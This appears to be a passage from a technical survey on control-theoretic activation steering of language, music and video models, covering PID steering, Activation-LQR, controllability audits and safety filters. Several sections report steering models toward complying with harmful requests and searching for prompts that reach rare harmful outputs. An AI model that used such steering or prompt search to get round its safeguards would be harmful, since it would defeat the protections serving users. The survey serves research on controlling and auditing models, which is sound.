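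The controller can also subtract an integral term, equal to 0.1 times the sum of all past errors. The sum grows while the error is positive. Once the system has settled, the sum is 2, so the integral term supplies the full 0.2 needed to cancel the disturbance and the error can be zero. The table starts from an error of 1, and its last row adds a derivative term with a gain of 0.1.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Eventually |
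|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| With integral | 1 | 0.45 | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0 |
| With integral and derivative | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

The integral term makes the error overshoot, because the sum of past errors is still too large when the error first reaches zero. Engineers usually add the derivative term to reduce this overshoot, since it resists rapid change.

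### PID Steering

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this rule across the layers of a network, with the layer number k in place of time. Their error r(k) is the usual steering vector, the difference in mean activations at layer k. A method that adds α·r(k) at each layer therefore applies an input proportional to the error, so Nguyen and colleagues argue that it should also leave an error behind. Their method, PID Steering, replaces the input with

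u(k) = Kp·r(k) + Ki·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd·[r(k) − r(k−1)].

The sequential version computes r(k) after applying the corrections at earlier layers, so the formula responds to any error those corrections leave.

For the analysis, they approximate each layer as linear near the desired activations. The average error e then follows

e(k+1) = A(k)·[e(k) − u(k)] + w(k),

where the matrix A(k) describes how layer k transforms small differences on average, and the disturbance w(k) collects the variation between prompts that A(k) does not capture. The stability result for the proportional and integral terms makes three assumptions:

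- No A(k) stretches a vector by more than a factor M.
- No matrix A(k)·(1 − Kp) stretches a vector by more than a factor q, with q below 1.
- q + M·Ki is below 1.

For example, if a layer can double a difference (M = 2) and Kp = 0.8, then q is at most 0.4 and any Ki below 0.3 satisfies the condition. A Kp near 1 can thus compensate for layers that amplify errors.

Under these assumptions the error is input-to-state stable, meaning that the effect of the initial error dies out and the remaining error stays within a bound set by the size of the disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the integral term cancels the matched part of the disturbance, which is the part that a control input could have produced, but not the rest. In classical theory, exact cancellation requires the disturbance to settle to a constant, but a language model has only a few dozen layers, each with different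 weights. They illustrated the effect on a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and on the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B. In both, the proportional controller left a constant error that the integral term removed.

For the derivative term, they prove that some positive gain Kd preserves stability and that the term does not enlarge the first overshoot. In the scalar example, whether the term reduces overshoot depends on how overshoot is measured. The first negative error shrinks from −0.044 to −0.031, but the error later reaches −0.101 instead of −0.087, because the term slows the approach to zero and gives the sum of past errors more time to grow. The term did reduce the overshoot in the two networks.

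In tests on text, PID Steering lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% for Llama 3 8B. With the proportional term alone, the same method lowered them to 0.7% and 1.2%, and the differences between the two controllers are no larger than the variation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues also steered models towards complying with harmful requests, which is both a common test of steering and an attack. On five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, PID Steering's success rate was 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points higher than that of ordinary difference vectors.

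The gains behaved roughly as the theory predicts. On Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell sharply as Ki rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. Large values of Ki caused instability when Kp was small, and a little derivative action suppressed that instability. But summing successive errors that point in similar directions produces a longer vector, so some of the improvement may come simply from stronger steering.

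### Whether PID Steering closes the loop

Nguyen and colleagues describe their design as closed loop, but Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that the method computes its control signals offline, "effectively yielding an open-loop solution".

The definition of PID Steering supports the objection. Every r(k) is an average over training prompts, so the vectors u(k) are fixed before inference. The program then adds the same vectors to the activations for every prompt, without measuring those activations first. An exception is when PID Steering supplies the vector for a technique that depends on the activation, such as directional ablation, which subtracts the activation's component along the vector.

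At least in the sequential version, the researchers still use some feedback while constructing the vectors. This is like running a thermostat on a typical winter day, recording the boiler's settings and replaying them every day afterwards. The replayed settings would make up for heat that the house always loses, but they would not adjust to an unusually cold day. Similarly, PID Steering can remove an error that most prompts share, and the measured improvements are consistent with this. Its stability theorem concerns the average error over the training prompts and gives no bound for an individual prompt that differs from them.

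By this standard, LiSeCo is closed loop because it reads each new activation before correcting it. Skifstad and colleagues argue that it can make unnecessarily large changes because it reacts at each layer without predicting the effect on later ones. Their own controller, the subject of the next section, combines live measurement with such predictions.

### Feedback over time in music

A PID controller can also work over time instead of across layers, measuring the model at every generation step. Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) do this in *Closing the Loop* for a transformer that writes music as a sequence of notes. They wanted to raise the pitch gradually during a piece, but their steering method could not make gradual changes.

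The method uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites each activation as a list of 4,096 features and keeps only the 128 largest. Steering adds λ·v to the features, where v represents high pitch, and then selects the largest 128 again. When λ is small, the added features are too weak to be among the largest 128, so the steering has no effect. As λ increases smoothly, the steering therefore starts abruptly.

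The controller measures the average strength of the 32 features most closely associated with the property and compares it with a target that rises smoothly over 64 steps. A PID rule uses the difference to set λ for the next note. If the features remain too weak, the integral term grows until λ is large enough for them to be selected. After that, λ can fall to the level needed to keep them selected. A cap limits the sum accumulated in the integral term.

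The controller raised the mean pitch from 68.8 semitones to 72.7 with an average steering strength λ of 1.15, while constant steering raised it to 72.3 with a λ of 3. The Fréchet Music Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real music, was 462 with the controller, 488 with constant steering and 382 without steering (lower is better). Without the integral term, the controller's average λ was only 0.66, too low to pass the threshold reliably.

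The results for longer notes were worse. The controller raised the mean duration from 8.0 to 18.9 ticks, while constant steering reached 22.2. The controller also damaged the music more, with 84.7% of the notes fitting a common scale, compared with 91.3% under constant steering at a similar average strength. Prokopiou and colleagues attribute this damage to the changes in λ within a piece. Feedback kept the measured features close to their target, but the controller did not measure this damage.

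Because the controller responds to the piece in progress, it can also reverse a change. In one test, it steered the music away from the style of its opening bars and then back, recovering 46 to 74% of the original character. Switching the steering off instead of steering back recovered 36 to 62%. Each of these experiments used only 20 to 40 pieces from one model, and none included listening tests.

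*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the same approach for robots, with a PID controller that adjusts the steering strength at each time step. It also trains a nonlinear controller by reinforcement learning to balance steering against completing the task.

The stability theorem for PID Steering does not cover the music controller, because it applies to control from layer to layer through approximately linear layers. The music controller acts over time, and its selection of 128 features creates abrupt jumps. The evidence for its stability is therefore experimental. When Prokopiou and colleagues changed the gains by up to a factor of two, the mean pitch stayed between 72.8 and 75.1 semitones.

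## Planning corrections across layers with linear-quadratic control

Neither LiSeCo nor PID Steering plans for how later layers will change a correction, and the change can be large. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The additions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When they changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's reversal changed with it. They suggest this helps explain why steering often needs very large vectors.

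Amo Alonso and Pavone call coordination across layers the natural next step for LiSeCo. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller from 1960, can provide this coordination if the layers behave almost linearly.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

LQR applies to systems of the form

x(k+1) = A(k)·x(k) + B(k)·u(k),

where x is the deviation from a target and u is the control input. It minimises a weighted sum of the squared deviations and the squared inputs. Stanford's *Linear quadratic regulator* (2009), a set of lecture notes, describes these as competing aims, because a large input can remove a deviation quickly.

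Suppose a network has two layers and the error is a single number that starts at 1. The first layer leaves the error unchanged and the second doubles it. The controller adds a correction u(1) after the first layer and u(2) after the second. The cost is u(1)² + u(2)² + x(3)², where x(3) is the final error.

The calculation works backwards from the second layer, which turns an error x(2) into 2x(2). The last correction should minimise u² + (2x(2) + u)². The best choice is u = −x(2), which leaves a final error of x(2) and makes the sum 2x(2)². The first correction leaves an error of 1 + u before the second layer, so it should minimise u² + 2(1 + u)², which gives u = −2/3. This correction reduces the error to 1/3, the second layer doubles it to 2/3, and the second correction of −1/3 leaves a final error of 1/3.

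The table compares this plan with two simpler rules, and repeats the comparison for a second layer that halves the error.

| | Second layer doubles the error | Second layer halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| First correction under LQR | −0.67 | −0.11 |
| Second correction under LQR | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Cost under LQR | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Cost if each correction considers only the error right after it | 0.75 | 0.28 |
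| Cost if the first correction removes the whole error | 1 | 1 |

LQR corrects early when the next layer would amplify the error and does little when the next layer would shrink it anyway. The other two rules make the same first correction in both cases.

For a layer that multiplies the error by a, with weight q on the squared error and r on the squared input, the backward calculation is

K(k) = a·S(k+1)/(S(k+1) + r) and S(k) = q + r·a·K(k).

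This is the Riccati recursion. S(k)·x² is the value function, here the lowest remaining cost, and the best input is −K(k)·x(k). With many coordinates, a, S and K become matrices, but the recursion remains exact, whereas diffusion guidance and controlled decoding usually have to estimate the value function. The gains K don't depend on the error, so a program can compute them before the run and then apply them to the error it measures during the run.

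### Activation-LQR

A transformer layer is nonlinear, but close to any given activation it behaves almost like a matrix, called its Jacobian, which records how much each output coordinate changes when an input coordinate changes slightly. Skifstad and colleagues use these matrices in a method called Activation-LQR:

1. Compute the steering vector at each layer k from prompts with and without the desired property. Let μ_k be its length and v_k the same vector scaled to length 1.
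2. Define the feature strength of an activation z_k as v_kᵀz_k, the dot product of the two vectors, and set the target β*_k = λμ_k. The user chooses λ, and μ_k adapts the target to the scale of each layer.
3. Compute each layer's Jacobian at the average activation for prompts with the desired property.
4. Run the Riccati recursion backwards through the layers to obtain the gain matrices K_k.
5. During generation, measure z_k at the last token position and add u_k = (β*_k − v_kᵀz_k)·K_k v_k to the layer's output.

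The first four steps happen once, and the fifth happens at every layer for every new token. If the target is 5 and the measured strength is 3, the correction is 2K_k v_k. If the measured strength is 6, the correction is −K_k v_k. Activation-LQR therefore also pushes an activation back when it has gone past the target, whereas LiSeCo makes no correction when the measured strength is acceptable.

The vector K_k v_k is the same for every prompt. It contains the plan for the remaining layers, calculated along one average path, and feedback sets only the sign and size of the correction.

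### Whether one linear model fits many prompts

Reusing the gains makes sense only if a layer's Jacobians are similar across prompts, which is a stronger requirement than linearity at one input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs linear maps that reproduce the model's output almost exactly, but each input text needs its own map.

Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, similarity was about 0.5 in the middle layers. They found similar patterns in Llama and Qwen models. The linear model therefore fits worst in the middle layers, where steering usually works best.

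Even a high score leaves some doubt, because the measure compares only the directions in which a layer's output varies most and how strongly it varies along them, not which inputs cause the variation. For example, the maps (x, y) → (x, 0) and (x, y) → (y, 0) would score a perfect 1, but a correction to x passes through the first map and disappears in the second. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct measure, the size of the difference between whole Jacobians. Across 20 prompts for a video model, these differences were much smaller than those between random matrices.

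Activation-LQR's linear model also leaves out curvature, the way a vector's effect changes as the vector itself changes, so it cannot identify directions of high curvature. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) finds that these directions account for only 1 to 5% of a standard steering vector's squared length. Steering along them alone had the opposite of the intended effect in 53 to 100% of cases, depending on the condition. Removing them improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested.

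### The tracking-error bound

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the activations can be from a reference path. Let x(k) be the deviation from that path at layer k. Then

‖x(k)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k,1)‖·‖x(1)‖ + Σ ‖Φ(k,i+1)‖·( ‖ε(i)‖ + ½L(i)·‖x(i)‖² ), summed over i = 1, …, k−1.

Here Φ(k,j) is the product of the matrices A − K for layers j to k−1, each of which combines a layer with its correction. The first term is what remains of the initial error, and the sum collects the errors added at each layer. L(i) bounds the linearisation error at layer i, which grows with the square of the deviation. The term ε(i) arises because the reference path consists of averages, and passing an average activation through a layer doesn't give exactly the average at the next layer.

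The bound is useful only if the matrices A − K are contracting, meaning they shrink errors. Suppose the initial error is 1 and each layer adds 0.1. The bound settles at 0.2 if the corrected layers halve existing errors, but exceeds 4 after ten layers if they multiply existing errors by 1.1.

A corollary bounds the error in the feature strength v_kᵀz_k. Its proof assumes that the reference path already has the target strength λμ_k, but the method builds that path from average activations, whose strength may differ. The theorem also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation x, while Activation-LQR responds only to the part along v_k. Its steering rule would replace A − K with A − K v vᵀ, which may contract less or not at all.

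The researchers estimated the constants L(i) from experiments on Gemma 2 2B. They used LQR to steer the activations for random prompts towards other prompts' paths, calculated L(i) from the errors and took the largest value at each layer. The bound held at every layer in ten runs. Activations outside the sample may have larger values, so these runs illustrate the theorem but do not guarantee the bound in general. The bound was looser for adversarial prompts and for Japanese prompts steered towards a path for computer code, although tracking remained stable.

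Even with certified constants, the corollary would limit only a feature score within one forward pass. Like LiSeCo's theorem, it does not limit how often the finished text is toxic.

### What steering achieved and what it cost

For the toxicity test, each model continued 1,000 prompts by up to 100 tokens, and the researchers repeated this five times. A separate classifier counted the toxic continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model, so a large rise suggests less natural writing. The truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table includes five of the seven baselines.

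| Method | Llama 3 8B: toxic | Perplexity | Gemma 2 2B: toxic | Perplexity | Qwen 2.5 14B: truthfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.14% | 6.74 | 4.16% | 8.95 | 53.2 | 78.8 |
| Fixed vector (ActAdd) | 0.56% | 12.56 | 1.10% | 11.42 | 55.9 | 61.0 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.72% | 7.92 | 0.50% | 8.70 | 55.8 | 80.3 |
| PID Steering | 0.70% | 7.59 | 0.86% | 8.20 | 53.3 | 80.2 |
| ODESteer | 0.70% | 8.72 | 0.58% | 11.62 | 71.6 | 78.1 |
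| Setpoint PID | 0.66% | 8.10 | 0.80% | 11.68 | 61.5 | 75.9 |
| Activation-LQR | 0.12% | 8.35 | 0.18% | 12.26 | 76.3 | 71.7 |

Activation-LQR's clearest success was on Llama, where about 6 in 5,000 continuations were toxic, compared with 257 without steering, and perplexity rose by 24%. On Gemma, it again produced the fewest toxic texts but had the highest perplexity of all the methods. Mean-AcT, which shifts activations by the difference between two averages, reduced the share of toxic texts on Gemma to 0.50% with no rise in perplexity. Which method is better on Gemma depends on whether a further reduction of 0.3 percentage points justifies the higher perplexity.

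Activation-LQR raised Qwen's truthfulness score by 23 points but lowered its MMLU score by 7. ODESteer, a method based on barrier functions, achieved most of that gain and lost less than a point on MMLU. On Llama 3 8B, however, Activation-LQR raised the truthfulness score from 46.2 to 63.6 with no drop in MMLU. The contrasting examples came from the multiple-choice version of the benchmark used to measure truthfulness, so some of the gain may reflect how that benchmark defines truth.

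Setpoint PID is the most informative comparison for Activation-LQR because it measures the same feature strength during generation and aims at the same target, but has no model of the layers. On Llama 3 8B, setpoint PID scored 63.0 for truthfulness, which differs from Activation-LQR's score by no more than the variation between runs. The advantage of planning is clearer with strong steering. On Llama 3.2 1B, both controllers reduced toxic continuations to 0.04%, but perplexity rose from 8.9 to 192 with setpoint PID and only to 11.9 with Activation-LQR.

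In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, setpoint PID removed more toxicity than Activation-LQR at the same small λ. With Llama 3 8B at λ = 1, for instance, 2.7% of continuations were toxic under setpoint PID and 13.2% under Activation-LQR. Skifstad and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since LQR also minimises the size of its corrections. When λ was high enough to reduce toxicity to 2% or less, Activation-LQR produced more varied word pairs on the four Llama and Qwen models, but setpoint PID did so on both Gemma models. So planning across layers helps some models under strong steering, but these results don't show that it is better in general.

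The method also takes time and memory. On Llama 3 8B, it slowed generation from 47 to 34 tokens per second, about the same as setpoint PID, while a fixed vector caused no slowdown. The gain matrices added 2.0 GB to the model's 9.6 GB. Steering a single property would require only the vectors K_k v_k, which take very little memory.

The same controller can also push a model towards harmful output.

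### Video models and a reduced state

Full Jacobian matrices are too large to store for large video models. In one model that Hong and colleagues steered, an activation for a 41-frame video has about 88 million numbers, so a single Jacobian would take up over 30 petabytes. They keep only 64 directions, chosen from the differences between pairs of prompts with and without a feature, and run LQR on those. Their sequence of states passes through every layer of one denoising step and on to the next, so one controller plans across both the depth axis and the generation axis. In the main experiments, the controller steers by shifting the text embeddings that guide the video.

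GPT-4o judged whether the videos contained prohibited content. The average violation rate fell from 36.9% to 14.6% for Wan 2.1 and from 31.5% to 12.2% for HunyuanVideo 1.5. The best competing methods lowered it to 26.1% and 28.6%, respectively. The steered videos also differed more from the originals than videos from any competing method did. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the larger changes needed to remove harmful content.

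*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) proposes a similar reduced controller for models that choose robot actions, to make them less sensitive to corrupted images and changes in camera position.

Reducing the state adds two errors to the bound, one for the part of the feature outside the 64 directions and one for the influence of the discarded directions on the retained ones. If the example prompts don't cover the relevant concept, the controller may not detect it. The guarantee holds only while the second error stays below an assumed limit, so Hong and colleagues recommend combining the controller with prompt filtering or moderation of the finished videos.

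## Which outputs can be reached: controllability of language models

Every controller described so far works only if some allowed input can produce the desired behaviour. Control theorists check this condition before designing a controller. The reachable set consists of the outputs that allowed input sequences can produce from a given starting state within a given time. A system is controllable on a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting state.

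In the heated room from the opening section, it is 10 degrees outside and the heater's input can be anything from 0 to 1. If the room starts at 20 degrees, ten periods without heat bring it down to 13.5, while full heat keeps it at 20. If it starts at 15 degrees, it can end up anywhere between 11.7 and 18.3 after ten periods. For these two starts, the room is therefore controllable on the range they share, from 13.5 to 18.3 degrees. No thermostat, however well tuned, can bring it to 25.

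Reachability limits what both operators and attackers can do with prompts. An operator can't make a model write informally by choosing prompts better if no prompt has that effect. A hostile user can search for a prompt that makes the model explain how to build a weapon, but the search can succeed only if such a prompt exists.

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples its tokens can in principle produce any text after any prompt, though usually with negligible probability. A useful definition of reachability therefore has to require more than a positive probability, and researchers have added different requirements.

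### Controllability among meaningful sentences

Soatto and colleagues call a model controllable if, for every "meaningful" sentence, some input makes the model produce that sentence in a finite number of steps with probability close to 1. A sentence is meaningful if it could be assembled from segments of text on the Internet. This restriction excludes most possible outputs, because almost all sequences of tokens are gibberish.

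They derive conditions for controlling a conversation in which the user and the model take turns writing one token each. The user wants the last ℓ tokens of the transcript to take chosen values, but writes only every other token and must get the model to produce the rest. This is possible only if the model's next token is a surjective function of the earlier text for any fixed values of the ℓ − 2 most recent tokens, meaning that every possible next token can be produced by some choice of the text before them. Their sufficient condition is much stronger. There must be one position in the text where, whatever the rest of the text is, trying every possible token produces every possible next token exactly once.

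Soatto and colleagues postulate that a well-trained model is surjective on meaningful sentences and effectively one-to-one once sentences with the same meaning count as one. Their conclusion that chatbots are controllable depends on this postulate, which they do not check on a real network.

The definitions also have gaps. Soatto and colleagues do not say how long a segment must be, although the set of meaningful sentences depends heavily on it. They call a model well trained if, for some positive threshold θ, every sentence it produces with probability θ or more is meaningful. Any model passes if θ is large enough, because then no sentence reaches the threshold. They also accept that they cannot predict the reachable set of a model given gibberish. This is a serious gap for security, because automated searches for harmful prompts often return strings that no person would write.

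### Short prompts and single tokens

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) put up to k control tokens, which can be any tokens, in front of a fixed text and use greedy decoding to remove randomness. A target token is reachable if some choice of control tokens makes it the next token. The model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of texts and targets if at most a fraction ε of the targets are unreachable with up to k control tokens. Nosrati and colleagues class this kind of prompting as open-loop control because the user chooses the tokens before generation starts.

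Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit for a single attention layer. At each position, attention adds up one vector per token, each multiplied by a raw weight, and then divides by the sum of the raw weights. Let g be the sum of the raw weights on the fixed text, and let y be the output that this text would produce alone. Before the division, the fixed text contributes g·y. The control tokens contribute a vector of length at most k·W·V, where W is the largest raw weight a control token can receive and V is the greatest length of its vector. To produce a target output, the control tokens must cancel the part of g·y that is perpendicular to the target. Writing y⊥ for the perpendicular part of y, the target is therefore unreachable if

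‖y⊥‖ > k·W·V/g.

Suppose ‖y⊥‖ = 2, g = 10, W = 4 and V = 1. Each control token can offset at most 0.4, so four tokens cannot reach the target. The theorem does not rule out reaching it with five.

Unlike a search, a result of this kind can prove that a target is unreachable. But the theorem covers only one attention layer, while a transformer contains dozens, with other operations in between. W also grows exponentially with the sizes of the vectors, so the bound may exclude very little in practice.

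Bhargava and colleagues tested whole models by searching for control tokens that produced the desired output. They used Falcon models with 7 and 40 billion parameters and a Llama model with 7 billion. All three date from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The fixed texts were short passages from Wikipedia.

| Target token | Reachable with up to 10 control tokens |
|---|---|
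| The token that actually came next | At least 97%, all models |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | At least 85%, all models |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole likelihood ranking | 46%, Falcon 7B |

These are lower bounds, because the search can miss a prompt that works. Even so, the last row casts doubt on the sufficient condition of Soatto and colleagues. If the condition held at the position of a control token, changing that one token could reach any target.

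Among the randomly drawn targets that the search reached, unlikely tokens needed about as many control tokens as likely ones. Four or fewer control tokens were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Someone who searches for the right prompt may therefore easily obtain an output that is very rare in ordinary use. However, the experiments covered only a single next token, and a harmful answer is hundreds of tokens long.

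### Inputs other than text

The reachable set also depends on what the user can change. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) considers a user who chooses the vectors that enter the first layer instead of choosing tokens. In most modern transformers, each block normalises its input x, computes a function of the result and adds the function's output to x. Normalisation limits the size of the function's input, so the function can shift x only by a limited distance. If x is a single number, every output is reachable, because x plus a bounded continuous shift passes through every value as x runs from very negative to very positive. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to thousands of dimensions, and a stack of such blocks can also reach every output.

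Every output of the last layer therefore has some input that produces it, whatever safety training the model has had. Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained. They also proved a similar result for diffusion models that add no fresh noise, where almost any image has a starting noise that leads to it.

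People who type prompts can't supply arbitrary vectors, because each token has one fixed vector. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to prompts, and that an input may exist without anyone being able to find it.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) compare the activations that prompts and steering vectors can produce. Prompts are countable, so they can produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space. They prove that steering with a difference-of-means vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce. An adversary could choose a vector that reproduces a prompt's activation at one token, but the activation at the next token would then almost surely be one that no prompt can produce.

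They conclude that being able to steer a model easily through its activations doesn't show that users can get the same behaviour with prompts. This warning is sound, but users may still be able to get the behaviour, because the theorem is about exact equality of activations. Many different activations lead to the same next token, so a prompt can produce the same text as a steering vector without reproducing its activations.

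### GenCtrl: estimating the reachable set by sampling

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reachable set of a full model by sampling, since nobody can calculate it. The paper treats a dialogue as the controlled system. The dialogue starts from an opening text, the user's messages are the inputs, and a sensor scores each reply, for example for formality from 0 to 1.

A model can produce only countably many texts, so there may be gaps between the scores it can reach. An estimate that filled in a whole interval would then include scores that never occur, so GenCtrl divides the scale into Q cells. It draws the user's inputs from a chosen distribution, runs the dialogue to the turn of interest and scores the reply, repeating this J times from the same opening. The estimated reachable set is all scores within a set tolerance of an observed score. For formality, the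 tolerance is 0.1 and there are 10 cells.

The auditor picks a probability threshold ε (unrelated to the ε in k-ε controllability) and ignores any cell that the sampled dialogues would reach with a lower probability. A single dialogue misses a cell above the threshold with probability at most 1 − ε, and J independent dialogues all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^J. With Q cells, the chance of missing at least one is at most Q·(1 − ε)^J. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the sample size:

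J ≥ max( Q, log(δ/Q) / log(1 − ε) ).

For Q = 10 and δ = ε = 0.05, the second expression is log(0.005)/log(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 dialogues are enough. Q matters only when the number of cells is large compared with 1/ε. The formula requires no knowledge of the model, an advantage over the theorems above. In a check with Gemma3-4B, about 40 dialogues were enough to reach the guaranteed coverage.

Raising the confidence by reducing δ to 0.001 increases the number of dialogues only to 180, whereas lowering the threshold ε to 0.001 increases it to 5,296. One of the paper's examples, with 8 cells and ε = 0.001, gives 2,204 dialogues, but the formula requires 5,073. The calculation apparently mixes logarithms to different bases. With 2,204 dialogues, a cell exactly at the threshold would go unvisited 11% of the time.

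To estimate controllability, GenCtrl repeats the procedure from n different openings and keeps only the cells that the model reached from all of them. The aim is to find the cells that at least a share 1 − λ of openings can reach. With λ = 0.1, a cell that fewer than 90% of openings can reach survives all n comparisons with probability below 0.9^n. This leads to

n ≥ log(ω·δ′)/log(1 − λ),

where ω is the permitted error from wrongly included cells and δ′ is the chance of exceeding it. Every one of the n reachable sets must also be accurate, so each needs a much smaller δ than before. For 10 cells, λ = 0.1, the other error limits at 0.05 and an overall confidence of 95%, one workable choice is 62 openings with 204 dialogues each, or 12,648 dialogues in total.

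This rule can also make the estimate too small, although Cheng and colleagues state that it never leaves out a cell that belongs in the set. A cell that 95% of openings can reach has only about a 4% chance of remaining in the estimate after 62 comparisons, so a cell outside the estimated controllable set may still be reachable from nearly every opening.

### What three small models could reach

In the main experiment, the user asked for a story with a randomly chosen level of formality. If the reply missed the target, the model received an automatic message with the requested and produced levels and a request to try again, for up to five turns. The openings came from another language model.

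None of the three models was fully controllable when it received only the request, and all tended to write too formally. For Gemma3-4B, the controllable set after five turns covered about half of the formality range or less (Amo Alonso and Pavone give both descriptions). When the first message also contained five example texts at different levels of formality, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

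Results varied across other tasks. The table shows the share of the range that was in the controllable set when the first message contained five examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality of a story | Not all | All | All |
| Even or odd number | Not all | All | Not all |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

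Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones covered more of the formality range. Without examples, even the largest missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. All of these models are small, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

A model can also be able to reach every output without following requests. Two image models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced every level of colour saturation, but the levels had almost no correlation with those requested. Controlling such a model would first require finding out which requests lead to which results.

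Feedback didn't reliably correct errors either. In one dialogue, the user asked Qwen3-4B for a text that was 96.31% formal, and the model kept producing texts above 99.6%. Each time the user said the answer was too formal, the model replaced a phrase, changing "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back to "at once". These answers count as successes in GenCtrl because they are within the tolerance of 0.1, but the dialogue was not converging on the target.

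### What an unvisited cell proves

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the rest of the range in the Gemma3-4B experiment as "provably-not-reachable" and write that no admissible sequence of interventions can push the output there. This is true only if "admissible" means the messages that the experiment sampled. Without examples, the user's first message was a fixed sentence asking for a story, in which only the number varied, and the scores determined the later messages. With five examples added to the first message, the same model covered the whole range. Cheng and colleagues had also checked beforehand that some input could reach the levels they requested.

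Even for the sampled messages, the theorem covers only cells with a probability of at least ε. It guarantees that at least 95% of audits like this one would visit every such cell. A harmful output that ordinary users would trigger in 1% of conversations would occur about 10,000 times in a million conversations, but an audit with 104 dialogues would miss it about 35% of the time. Lowering ε to one in a million would take about 5.3 million dialogues from each opening.

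Hostile users present a harder problem because they don't draw prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million produces the harmful output every time. The 104 dialogues have about a 0.01% chance of including such a prompt, so the audit would almost certainly miss the cell, but anyone who knows the prompt can still reach it at will. The search results of Bhargava and colleagues show that this concern is realistic.

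Each certificate of this kind applies only to the prompt distribution that the auditor sampled. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee does not transfer to new inputs, new openings or a new sensor. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that such certificates hold independently of any particular prompt distribution, but only the underlying theorem holds for every distribution.

A safety claim based on such an audit should therefore name the input distribution and ε. If the inputs are representative of real conversations, the audit can support a claim about ordinary use. If the auditor draws them from an automated attack instead, the result covers the outputs that this attack produces with probability ε or more, but not those that only a better attack would produce. A single successful prompt proves that a harmful output is reachable. No one has proved that a harmful output is unreachable for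 a full language model, which would require an argument about every prompt.

An operator who cannot show that a harmful output is unreachable can still try to make it unreachable. Soatto and colleagues point out that controllability helps the designer as well as the attacker, because a designer who can steer a model can change its sampling to avoid a set of toxic sentences, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles. They want the correction to come before the model enters that set, so the designer also has to know which partial texts lead there.

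## Predicting harm before it happens: backward reachability and safety filters

A text that is about to turn harmful often contains nothing harmful yet, so a classifier that scores only the words so far may detect the problem too late. Control engineers handle this kind of problem by working backwards from failure. They find all the states from which no allowed action can prevent failure, then build a safety filter that keeps the system out of those states.

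### When it is too late to brake

The car from the section on lookahead is a simple example. Its speed can change by up to 2 metres per second each second. The margin ℓ(s) is a number that is negative when the state s is a failure. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall in metres, which becomes negative if the car goes through the wall.

At 5 metres from the wall and 6 metres per second, the margin is 5, so nothing has gone wrong yet. But the car needs 6 metres to stop, and the safety value captures this:

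V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t of ℓ(s(t)) ].

The minimum gives the value at the worst moment of a run that starts at s, and the maximum gives that value under the controller's best policy. For the car, the best policy is full braking, so V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance.

| Speed (metres per second) | Stopping distance (metres) | V at 11 metres | V at 5 metres |
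|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 8 | 12 | −1 | −7 |

The states with negative V form the backward reachable tube. At 6 metres per second it covers the last 6 metres before the wall, and at 8 metres per second the last 12. If the analysis looks only a fixed time ahead, the tube contains only the states that fail within that horizon, so a short horizon can miss an unavoidable crash. In the example, the car is still 1 metre short of the wall one second after braking begins, so a one-second horizon would miss the crash.

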